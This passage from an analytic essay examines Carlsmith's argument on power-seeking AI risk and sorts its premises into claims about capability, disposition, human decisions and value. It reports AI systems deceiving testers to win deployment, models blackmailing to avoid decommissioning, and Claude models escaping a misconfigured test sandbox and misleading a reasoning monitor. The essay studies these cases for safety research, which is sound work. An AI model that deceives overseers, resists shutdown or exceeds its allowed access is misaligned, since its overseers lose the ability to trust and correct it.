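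Both now assign premise four a probability of 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.324. If they accept Carlsmith's other credences, and if changing this one doesn't change the others, each person's total falls from about 5.1% to about 2.6%.

If the governments then repealed their licensing laws and companies started releasing whatever sells, the optimist about regulation would have to go back to 0.90, which would return her total to 5.1%. The optimist about training never relied on those laws, so she would stay at 2.6%. If the tests turned out to have missed the most dangerous situations, the optimist about training would go back to 5.1%, and the optimist about regulation would have no reason to change her estimate.

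Someone who found both kinds of evidence convincing could halve both probabilities, for a total of about 1.3%. But it would be a mistake to halve the second probability because of the licensing laws, or the first because of the tests alone, since good test results don't show that companies will be careful.

Sorting the premises affects which evidence should change the estimate, but not how the estimate is calculated. Halving the probability of great harm or of Timelines would also give about 2.6%. A claim about human decisions carries no more weight in the product than a claim about capability, and calling a premise mixed doesn't make it less likely.

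### Disempowerment

Premise five depends on both what AI systems can do and what people will do to stop them. Carlsmith's main doubt is whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of control. For comparison, he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A sixteenth of that damage, spread over the whole world, would be enough to make premise four true.

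The capability claim here is relative. A system's skill at hacking matters less than how well its attacks work against the defences of its time, which other AI systems may help to run. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform the best organisations with the best tools. Some routes to power are also slow or hard to hide. Making advanced chips requires factories that cost billions of dollars, and developing new weapons may require laboratories and physical experiments.

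Correction belongs on the human side. It means that people notice the power-seeking and prevent the systems from gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith distinguishes between being unable to correct a system and being unwilling to accept the downsides of doing so. In one of his examples, a system has made so many backup copies of itself that people could remove it only by an extreme step such as shutting down the internet. They might well be able to do that, but whether to do it is a human decision, and they might have to make it before they were sure how bad things were.

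Premise five also contains a claim about disposition, though Carlsmith doesn't mention it among his reasons for doubt. A system might seek some power in unintended ways but be unwilling to do everything a complete takeover requires. He notes elsewhere that developers might succeed in removing the most harmful tendencies, such as directly injuring people, from a system that remained misaligned in other ways.

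Thorstad presses this point much harder. The argument needs the claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which he thinks is far stronger than the claim that they would pursue power at all. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

Carlsmith can partly answer Thorstad's objection, because his premise is about power-seeking "in aggregate". Many systems could each take a moderate amount of power, without any one of them wanting to control everything, until humans had almost none left. So a critic can't refute the premise just by showing that no single system would aim at world domination. The objection still partly applies, since the systems would have to keep taking power while humans lost the last of their influence, and systems that placed even moderate value on human control might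 stop before then.

### Catastrophe

Premise six is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is a value claim, since it concerns how good or bad an outcome would be. Two people could agree completely about what AI systems can do, what they are disposed to do and what humans will decide, and still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe. The three kinds of claim therefore don't cover the whole argument.

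This premise does depend on some facts. Carlsmith considers whether AI systems might create a good future after taking control, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent agents come to share the right objectives. He doubts that agents would adopt objectives just because they are right. He argues that if people program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. He also mentions other grounds for optimism, such as that the systems might be conscious and happy, or partly aligned with human values. These are factual questions, some of them about AI disposition, but how much any of this would make up for the loss of human control is a question of value.

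Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This raises a problem because he counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". Carlsmith also notes that the AI systems in control might still be able to choose a very good future if they wanted to. On a loose enough reading, the potential would then survive even if nobody expected the systems to choose that future. Carlsmith therefore prefers to ask about futures that could realistically happen.

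Thorstad lists several arguments from moral philosophy for denying the premise. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, so an empty future needn't be a great loss. Others argue that our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous.

Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of 95%. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess his premises. Their median for this one was 40%, as reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023). Carlsmith replies that the question is largely philosophical or ethical, which makes him less inclined to defer to them. That seems reasonable, because a good record of predicting elections or wars is at best weak evidence of good judgement about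 what makes a future valuable.

The disagreement still makes a large difference to the total. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, replacing 95% with 40% reduces the product from about 5.1% to about 2.2%. That is a larger reduction than either optimist made in the example above, and someone could make it while agreeing with Carlsmith on every fact about AI and the people who build it.

The table sorts all six premises. If a premise has several parts, each part has its own row. "Supporting" marks a claim that the premise relies on but is not mainly about.

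| Premise | Kind of claim | What would make this part false |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI capability | Nobody can make machines with the abilities of an APS system by 2070. |
| Timelines | Human decision (supporting) | Investors and governments don't pay for the work, or governments halt it. |
| Incentives | Human decision | The people able to build APS systems have little to gain from the work those systems would do. |
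| Incentives | AI capability (supporting) | Systems that lack planning or strategic awareness can do the work as well and as cheaply. |
| Alignment difficulty | AI disposition, including the engineering claim | Affordable training methods reliably produce systems that don't seek power on the inputs they meet. |
| Alignment difficulty | Human decision | Misaligned systems don't look attractive to anyone able to deploy them, or operators reliably keep systems to safe inputs. |
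| High-impact failures | Human decision | Nobody deploys systems that are less than fully PS-aligned, or people respond to warning shots in time. |
| High-impact failures | AI disposition | The systems in use never meet inputs on which they seek power, or care too little about the long term to seek much. |
| High-impact failures | AI capability | The systems are too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage. |
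| Disempowerment | AI capability | The systems can't overcome human institutions and the AI systems that help to defend them. |
| Disempowerment | Human decision | People accept the cost of correction while it can still work. |
| Disempowerment | AI disposition (supporting) | The systems seek some power but stop well short of taking all of it. |
| Catastrophe | Value | A future in which humans have permanently lost control would not be drastically worse. |
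| Catastrophe | AI disposition (supporting) | The systems in control would use their power to create a good future. |

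## Can the three kinds be kept apart when each affects the others?

To sort a premise, a reader imagines one thing changing while everything else stays the same. For example, the AI systems become weaker while their goals and their developers' plans don't change. In practice, things rarely change one at a time. Developers' choices affect how AI systems turn out, the systems' behaviour affects what people decide to use, and new abilities can affect both. A critic could fairly say that the three kinds of claim can be separated only in theory.

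### Developers shape dispositions

Developers choose the training method, the behaviour to reward and how much to spend on safety. So a claim about what AI systems are disposed to do might seem to be a claim about what developers chose.

A disposition is different from its cause, and people find out about the two in different ways. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and then the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Anyone could find out what the researchers had chosen to reward by asking them, but the researchers had to run the simulation to find out that the agents would seize ramps.

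Premise three is about AI, and not only about human decisions, because of this gap between what developers choose and what they get. If developers could set a system's objectives directly, alignment would be easy for those who wanted it, and the only remaining uncertainty would be whether developers would choose it.

The technology also affects developers' decisions. People in the field use "alignment tax" to mean the extra money or lost performance that comes with a safer method. The size of the tax is a technical fact, but developers decide whether to accept it. A company that would accept a 5% loss of performance might refuse a 50% loss, so a discovery that reduced the tax could change how the company behaves without changing its values. Someone who predicts that companies will use unsafe methods is guessing both how large the tax will be and how much of it companies will accept, and either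 guess could be wrong.

### An AI system that deceives its testers

Deception is the hardest case for the sorting, because a disposition and a capability of the AI system help to produce a human decision. Carlsmith points out that planes and rockets can be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are. A strategically aware AI system might. His account of how this could lead to deployment comes down to six steps:

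1. The system has objectives that it could pursue better with more influence than it has in the laboratory, and it cares enough about the long term to wait for that influence. (AI disposition)
2. It understands what its testers want to see, even though it doesn't want the same things itself. (AI capability)
3. It behaves well in the tests and shows how useful it can be, because this makes people more likely to deploy it. (AI disposition)
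4. It is better at hiding its objectives than the testers are at finding them. (AI capability, relative to human skill and effort)
5. The developers come to believe that it is probably safe. (A human belief)
6. They weigh that belief against what they stand to gain and lose, and they deploy the system. (Human decision)

Tests can mislead people even when they test something very simple. Carlsmith quotes an account of the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so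 some of them escaped deletion.

Today's AI systems have at least part of what the second step requires. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

Some invented numbers show how deception can change a decision. Suppose that a company thinks a new system has a 70% chance of being practically PS-aligned. Its tests pass every aligned system and, the company believes, catch nine out of ten misaligned ones. If the system passes, the company's confidence should rise to

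0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

Suppose also that the company would gain 1 unit by deploying an aligned system and lose 5 by deploying a misaligned one. It should then deploy only if it is at least 5/6, or about 83%, confident that the system is aligned. At 96% confidence, it deploys. But if misaligned systems have learned to pass every time, a pass is no evidence of alignment. The company's confidence should still be 70%, so by its own standards it should not have deployed the system.

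Even so, the deception alone doesn't determine the decision. A company that suspected its tests were easy to fool would stay near 70% confidence and wait. A company that expected to lose only 2 units from a misaligned system would need just 67% confidence, so it would deploy at 70% even if nothing had deceived it. Carlsmith also divides the decision into what the developers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. Deception can influence their beliefs, but so can how hard they have looked for problems and how much experience they have had with similar ones.

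The claim that someone will deploy a misaligned system is therefore still a human decision claim, but evidence about AI can bear on it. In the earlier example, the optimist about regulation had no reason to change her estimate if safety tests turned out to have missed the most dangerous situations. That is right only if the licences don't rely on those tests. If regulators license whatever passes, a system that can fool the tests will get a licence, and she should raise her estimate too.

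An AI system could also take the decision to deploy it away from people. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the real world without anyone releasing it. The developers' security choices still matter in this case, but nobody chooses to deploy the system.

### People control the circumstances

A guarded research system can become practically PS-misaligned when someone connects it to a customer's bank account, even if nothing inside the system changes. If the same system can be aligned in one place and misaligned in another, misalignment may seem to be a fact about the people who decide where to use it.

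Carlsmith's distinction between shaping a system's objectives and controlling the inputs it receives helps separate claims about the system from claims about human decisions. Let B be the set of possible inputs on which the system would seek power in unintended ways, and let R be the set of inputs it will actually receive. The system is practically PS-misaligned if B and R overlap. B is a property of the system, while R depends mostly on the people using it. Connecting the bank account enlarges R without changing B.

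So practical PS-misalignment is a mixed property, and B is the part that belongs under AI disposition. An AI can have the same disposition in different circumstances, just as a wine glass is equally fragile in a padded box and on the edge of a table.

Carlsmith gives an example in which the two parts separate over time. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they do intellectual work in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan military campaigns and win senate races, so more and more people want to use them, and those who refuse fall behind. The chimpanzees may cooperate at first. But they never cared about helping people for its own sake, and each new use could give them a chance they didn't have in the laboratory to take power.

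B and R can also change each other. A system's actions change the world around it, which affects the inputs it receives later. A system that keeps learning after deployment may start to seek power in situations where it previously wouldn't have. Carlsmith notes that hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Making power easier to get has much the same effect as making someone greedier, and an AI system that becomes better at hacking can get some kinds of power more easily.

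Results from a weak system may therefore poorly predict what a stronger one with the same objectives would do. Researchers can best address this by reporting the conditions along with the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such experiments, which measure how abilities that could undermine human control emerge with a particular model, surrounding software, environment, task and budget.

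### People hand over power

People could also lose control of the future with the help of AI systems that have no wish to take it.

A small group with its own plans and ambitions might use AI systems that are superb at hacking, persuasion and weapons design but make no plans of their own. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and he counts organisations made up largely of people, such as nations and companies, as human agents even when they behave like a single agent. On his definitions, a dictator with extraordinary AI tools is a human threat. An argument for this route to catastrophe needs claims about what AI can do and what people will choose. Its only claim about AI disposition is that the systems would obey the group, which is nearly the opposite of what premises three and four require.

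A catastrophe of this general kind could also happen without a human villain. A company might let an AI system do its purchasing, then hiring, then long-term planning, because the system does these things well and the company's rivals are doing the same. Governments might then do likewise. Each step would be easy to reverse at the time, but twenty years later few people would know how to do the work, and it would be ruinous to stop using the systems.

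*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt AI takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which AI gradually erodes economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more broadly that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption could end human control by itself.

These cases are fairly easy to describe using all three kinds of claim, and would be much harder to describe using only capability and motivation. But the cases do show that the six premises leave out some routes to disaster, and that evidence of harmless AI dispositions would not rule those routes out.

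The line between power that people give AI and power that AI takes is blurry. Carlsmith counts power-seeking as misaligned only if it is unintended, and he isn't sure how to classify cases where designers think a system is quite likely to seek power in ways they don't want but deploy it anyway. He treats the power-seeking in these cases as unintended, but concedes that this "isn't particularly principled". He also notes that a misaligned system could gain most of its power peacefully by selling useful goods and services. For years, this might look the same as a successful business with good software.

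One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if people tried to take the power back. If the AI system would hand over the records and step aside, the obstacles are human, such as lost skills or fear of competitors. If it would hide the records, its disposition is part of the problem.

Deception can make this harder to judge. Carlsmith expects that AI systems trying to get deployed would have reason to appeal to people's moral concern about how AI systems are treated, whether or not that concern was justified (he thinks it sometimes would be). A government that gave AI systems legal rights after such an appeal would have made the decision itself, but perhaps based on false information.

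### Other ways of dividing the risk

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways things could go well. They begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four "survival stories", one of these premises fails. The right-hand column of the table shows where each story falls among the three kinds of claim.

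| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. | AI capability |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful. | Human decision |
| Alignment | The systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity. | AI disposition |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity. | AI capability, relative to human defences, and human decision |

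This classification handles a ban on research better than the six premises do. Cappelen and colleagues treat the ban separately, so a reader is less likely to count it twice.

It deals with deployment less well. Cultural plateau, as Cappelen and colleagues describe it, requires a ban that lasts for thousands of years. There is no separate story in which dangerous systems are possible and legal but companies choose not to use them. There is also no obvious place for a terrorist group with an obedient AI system, except under technical plateau, which by definition rules out systems powerful enough for misuse to destroy humanity.

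Even technical plateau depends partly on human decisions. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider relatively weak AI systems that cause human extinction over hundreds of years. They say this would not be a technical plateau, because the systems were powerful enough to cause extinction in the end. But whether weak systems can do that depends a great deal on how people respond over those centuries.

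Cappelen and colleagues don't regard their four stories as the only correct division. They accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's suggestion that there could be a fifth, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. They also agree with him that their method gives an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out ways to survive. Carlsmith's product leaves out ways to fail, so it is a lower bound.

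The two estimates shouldn't be treated as the ends of a single range, though. Carlsmith's stops at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people much freedom in their personal lives, which Carlsmith might well count as disempowerment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses categories closer to the three kinds. Its conditions for loss of control include "sufficient capabilities" to undermine human control and a "harmful propensity" to use them that way. It traces disagreement about the risk to disagreements about future capabilities, behavioural propensities (much the same as dispositions) and "deployment trajectories". Listing deployment separately improves on the six premises, where deployment has no premise of its own.

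"Deployment trajectories" is still a loose category, since it could cover which systems companies release, how many people use them and how much access those people give them. The definition of loss of control also involves a human decision, because it requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly but still possible, people could choose to do it.

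*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also separates capabilities from propensities and acknowledges that they interact. It focuses on whether AI systems will have dangerous capabilities and sets aside whether strict guardrails could contain them, partly because how well guardrails work depends on the system's propensities. It adds that whether safety measures are sufficient also depends on how capable the system is. Researchers can still use the division to decide what to measure first, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular safeguard will work.

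### What dependence does to the arithmetic

The three kinds of claim are distinct but not independent, because learning that a claim of one kind is true can change the probability of a claim of another kind. Multiplying the premises' probabilities doesn't require independence, since each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The calculation goes wrong if someone uses a premise's overall probability instead.

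To see how much this can matter, imagine two equally likely futures. In one, the AI industry is careful: there is a 20% chance that training produces misaligned systems, and a 20% chance that companies would deploy them. In the other, the industry is careless, and both chances are 80%. Averaged over the two futures, each claim has a probability of 50%, so a reader who ignored the connection would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 25%. The right answer is

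0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.34

If training has produced misaligned systems, the industry is probably careless, so the chance of deployment rises from 50% to 68%. Carelessness makes both misalignment and deployment more likely, even though one is a claim about AI and the other is about people.

The same problem affects the survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of each story on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each of the four a 50% chance gets a 6.25% probability that humanity is destroyed. But they point out that conflict between AI systems and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder. If a failure of alignment lowered the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%, the probability of destruction would rise to about 9.4% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75).

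Success in one area can also make success in another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and by 2040 there is a system that the same technology can't stop. They think people who are relying on a ban should prepare to use an accident to secure one, and should recognise that preventing accidents may make a ban less likely. They don't suggest that anyone should cause accidents.

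Human decisions can also affect dispositions after training. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues divide the worry about power-seeking into three probabilities: that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, that humanity treats it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both are true. Constantly destroying AI systems and replacing them with better ones, for instance, might make a desire for self-preservation much more dangerous. Including human treatment as a separate step shows this dependence and lets a reader ask how the last probability would change if people behaved better.

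The dependence matters most when new evidence arrives, because a single finding can change the probability of several premises. Suppose researchers discovered that AI systems could fool their testers much more easily than Carlsmith expected in 2021. Misaligned systems would look more attractive to deploy, so premise three might rise from 40% to 50%. Companies would deploy more of them and get fewer warnings, which might raise premise four from 65% to 75%. Correction would also be harder, so premise five might rise from 40% to 50%. If his other estimates stayed the same, the overall probability would rise from about 5.1% to about 9.3%. A reader who treated the discovery as evidence only about AI disposition, and so changed only premise three, would get 6.4%.

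## What do tests and incidents show about AI abilities and dispositions?

When Carlsmith chose his credences in 2021, he had little evidence except forecasts, analogies and experiments with simple systems. Researchers in late 2026 can test AI agents that work alone for hours, and they have records of a few agents breaking into real organisations' computers. This evidence nearly settles the Timelines premise but is much less informative about the Disempowerment premise. What it shows about AI dispositions depends on how far test results carry over to other situations.

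### What AI agents can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The estimates come from over a hundred software tasks.

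*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly measured horizons have grown. Ajeya Cotra built the forecasting model that Carlsmith cited for Timelines, and she now works at METR. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long a person would take to do them.

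METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

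Another METR experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), tested how much AI helps people with research. Each participant had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

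These weaknesses matter less for Timelines than they might seem to, because the premise allows until 2070 and an APS system has to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring power. If, for illustration, the required ability were completing a software project that would take an expert a full working year (2,000 hours), the time horizon would have to double about 7.4 times from 12 hours. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, but even at one doubling every five years, they could reach 2,000 hours in 2063. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, they would reach it in about 2069 at that slower rate.

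The calculation is crude because succeeding half the time isn't mastery, an APS system might need abilities that software tasks don't test, and some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even so, the calculation leaves room for progress to be eight or nine times slower than it has been.

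A reader who raises Timelines from 65% to 97% and keeps Carlsmith's other credences gets a total of about 7.7% instead of 5.1%. Raising Timelines to 100% would give 7.9%, so even spectacular new results on tests like METR's can now add very little to the estimate through this premise. They could still affect it through later premises, but the tests don't measure most of what is needed to assess those. For Incentives, it would be useful to compare agents with specialised systems that don't plan, but none of these measurements does that.

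Whether AI systems could disempower humans depends on how well they perform against opponents who are trying to stop them. METR's time horizon doesn't measure this, because nobody in its tests is trying to stop the agent. It is more like a count of chess puzzles solved than a chess rating, which is based on games against people who are trying to win. If attacking and defending AI systems both become ten times more capable, the balance between them may stay the same, or it may shift toward the attackers because the defenders were slower to adopt the new systems. The time horizon would rise by the same amount in both cases.

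The results on judgement may be more relevant to Disempowerment than the time horizons are. Taking control of a society and keeping it would be a long project in unfamiliar conditions, with no automatic check on whether each step had worked. If models stay weak at that kind of work, their skill at hacking or research could qualify them as APS systems even if they were poor at keeping power.

### Power is useful, but will an AI system seek it?

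Instrumental convergence starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal. A robot can't fetch coffee if somebody has switched it off, so staying on helps it get the coffee, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Resources and information would help too, as would preventing anyone from changing its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to make the idea of a convergent instrumental goal precise. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches at each choice and each chance event until it reaches a final outcome. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1, and it always chooses the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney picks the utility function at random, without favouring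 any outcome in advance. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if most agents with randomly picked utility functions would pursue it.

For example, suppose an agent has four possible outcomes, each equally likely to be its favourite. If it goes left, it can then choose any of three of them, and if it goes right, it gets the fourth. There is therefore a 75% chance that it will go left, where it has more power over what happens. If going left gave it a choice of 99 outcomes out of 100, the chance would be 99%.

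But if going left offered two of the four outcomes and going right offered the other two, the chance would be 50%, and thinking about power wouldn't help predict the choice. Tarsney proves a general result: no notion of power that works as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. He concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may not help much with prediction. It becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

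If that is right, tests on current systems are weak evidence about the cases that matter most to Carlsmith's argument. A model that can gain at most a little extra access during a test faces something like a choice between two equally small sets of outcomes. Its restraint in the test may not show what it would do if it could gain control of nearly everything.

Thorstad objected to earlier theorems because designers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, and the same objection applies here. Picking a utility function at random represents the ignorance of an outside observer. A company that has spent months training a model to leave other people's accounts alone knows a good deal more about the model's goals than that observer does, even if the training is imperfect.

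Tarsney points out other limits of the earlier theorems. Some assume that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. One, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assumes a world divided into regions, where the agent chooses how to distribute resources and fixed rules determine how those resources produce more. A result about that agent may not apply to an AI office assistant. Tarsney's version avoids several of these assumptions but still assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but argues that power isn't one of them.

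To get from "power would help" to "this system will seek power", several other things have to be true:

- The system chooses actions by comparing where they lead, and doesn't just act from habit or imitation.
- At least one of its options clearly offers more power than the others.
- Its developers have failed to train the tendency out of it.
- Seeking power looks better to it than the alternatives, given the risk of failure and anything it dislikes about the means.

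The employee in Carlsmith's example could want $10 million and still not steal it, because the last condition is also needed. Tarsney's outline of the argument for catastrophe relies on the claim about developers, that they would find it hard to be very confident, before deploying a system, that they had removed the tendency. He adds the premise that a superhuman agent which valued power would be catastrophically dangerous, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument. So a theorem about random goals can't do much by itself to raise Alignment difficulty. It matters more if training is unreliable, and researchers can test whether it is.

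### Can training change what models do?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied models that misbehave in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent at a company learns from emails that an executive plans to decommission it and is having an affair. The researchers measured how often a model resorted to blackmail, and they ran similar tests for sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Averaged over the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

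Some of the models' written reasoning closely fits instrumental convergence. One model was instructed to serve American interests, a goal that didn't mention survival. It reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could no longer serve those interests afterward.

The researchers further trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations. The amounts in the table are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

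| Further training | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI doesn't take the unethical option | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those dilemmas, with the reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
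| Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had only a small effect, despite closely resembling the test. Adding the reasons for that behaviour worked much better. The advice conversations were the most efficient, though they were the least like the test because the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

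After this training, a model in the same kind of dilemma still listed blackmail among its options, but rejected it as coercive and dishonourable and accepted the decommissioning. Survival was as useful to its goal as before, but the model was no longer disposed to use blackmail to secure it.

Kutasov and colleagues think fiction strongly influenced the original misbehaviour. The safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model given tools and a dramatic situation may have defaulted to behaving like AI characters in stories. In one test, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't make sabotage more useful, so usefulness alone can't explain the difference. Training models on documents about the constitution, together with new stories about admirable AI characters, reduced blackmail from 65% to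 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

These results are some reason to lower one's credence in Alignment difficulty, because they show that a fairly small amount of training can remove much of a bad tendency and that some of the improvement carries over to situations unlike the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents can now find some of these methods themselves. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and giving in to attempts to get around safety rules. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

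But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and a measurement can mislead when developers train on it directly. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near copies of a test's dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

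Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't, though they say they don't fully understand why. Lindsey adds that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may learn less in future from reading what models write.

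Even excellent test results can't rule out the High-impact failures premise, which requires only that some deployed systems receive some inputs on which they seek power. If a system misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour on similar inputs could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 cases of misbehaviour. This estimate assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of those the system will receive after deployment.

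Developers can't easily test how an AI system behaves on the most "dangerous inputs", the term *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses for situations in which a system could successfully go rogue. They have to test it somewhere safe and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Someone can therefore think well of today's models and still give premise three a high credence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who writes online as evhub (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

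### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside company had built, was misconfigured, and the model could reach the real internet.

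The incidents show considerable AI capability. In each run, a single model worked for between about 10 and 34 hours without human help. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, made plans and looked for ways past obstacles, including by looking for money to pay for something it needed. It published malicious software on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's live database. These actions show agentic planning and suggest a good deal of strategic awareness, although the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated.

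The incidents also provide a little evidence about how well AI systems can act against opposition. The repository's operators removed the software within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. Anthropic later ran some of its safeguards on the records of three incidents. Classifiers that look for hacking flagged more than 40% of the steps in each record, and one flagged step is enough to end a session. Another safeguard would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of an unreleased research model's.

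A third safeguard, an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When the monitor saw only the actions, it flagged about half. Results like these are more useful for assessing Disempowerment than a time horizon is, but each comes from a single model that wasn't trying to get past the safeguards.

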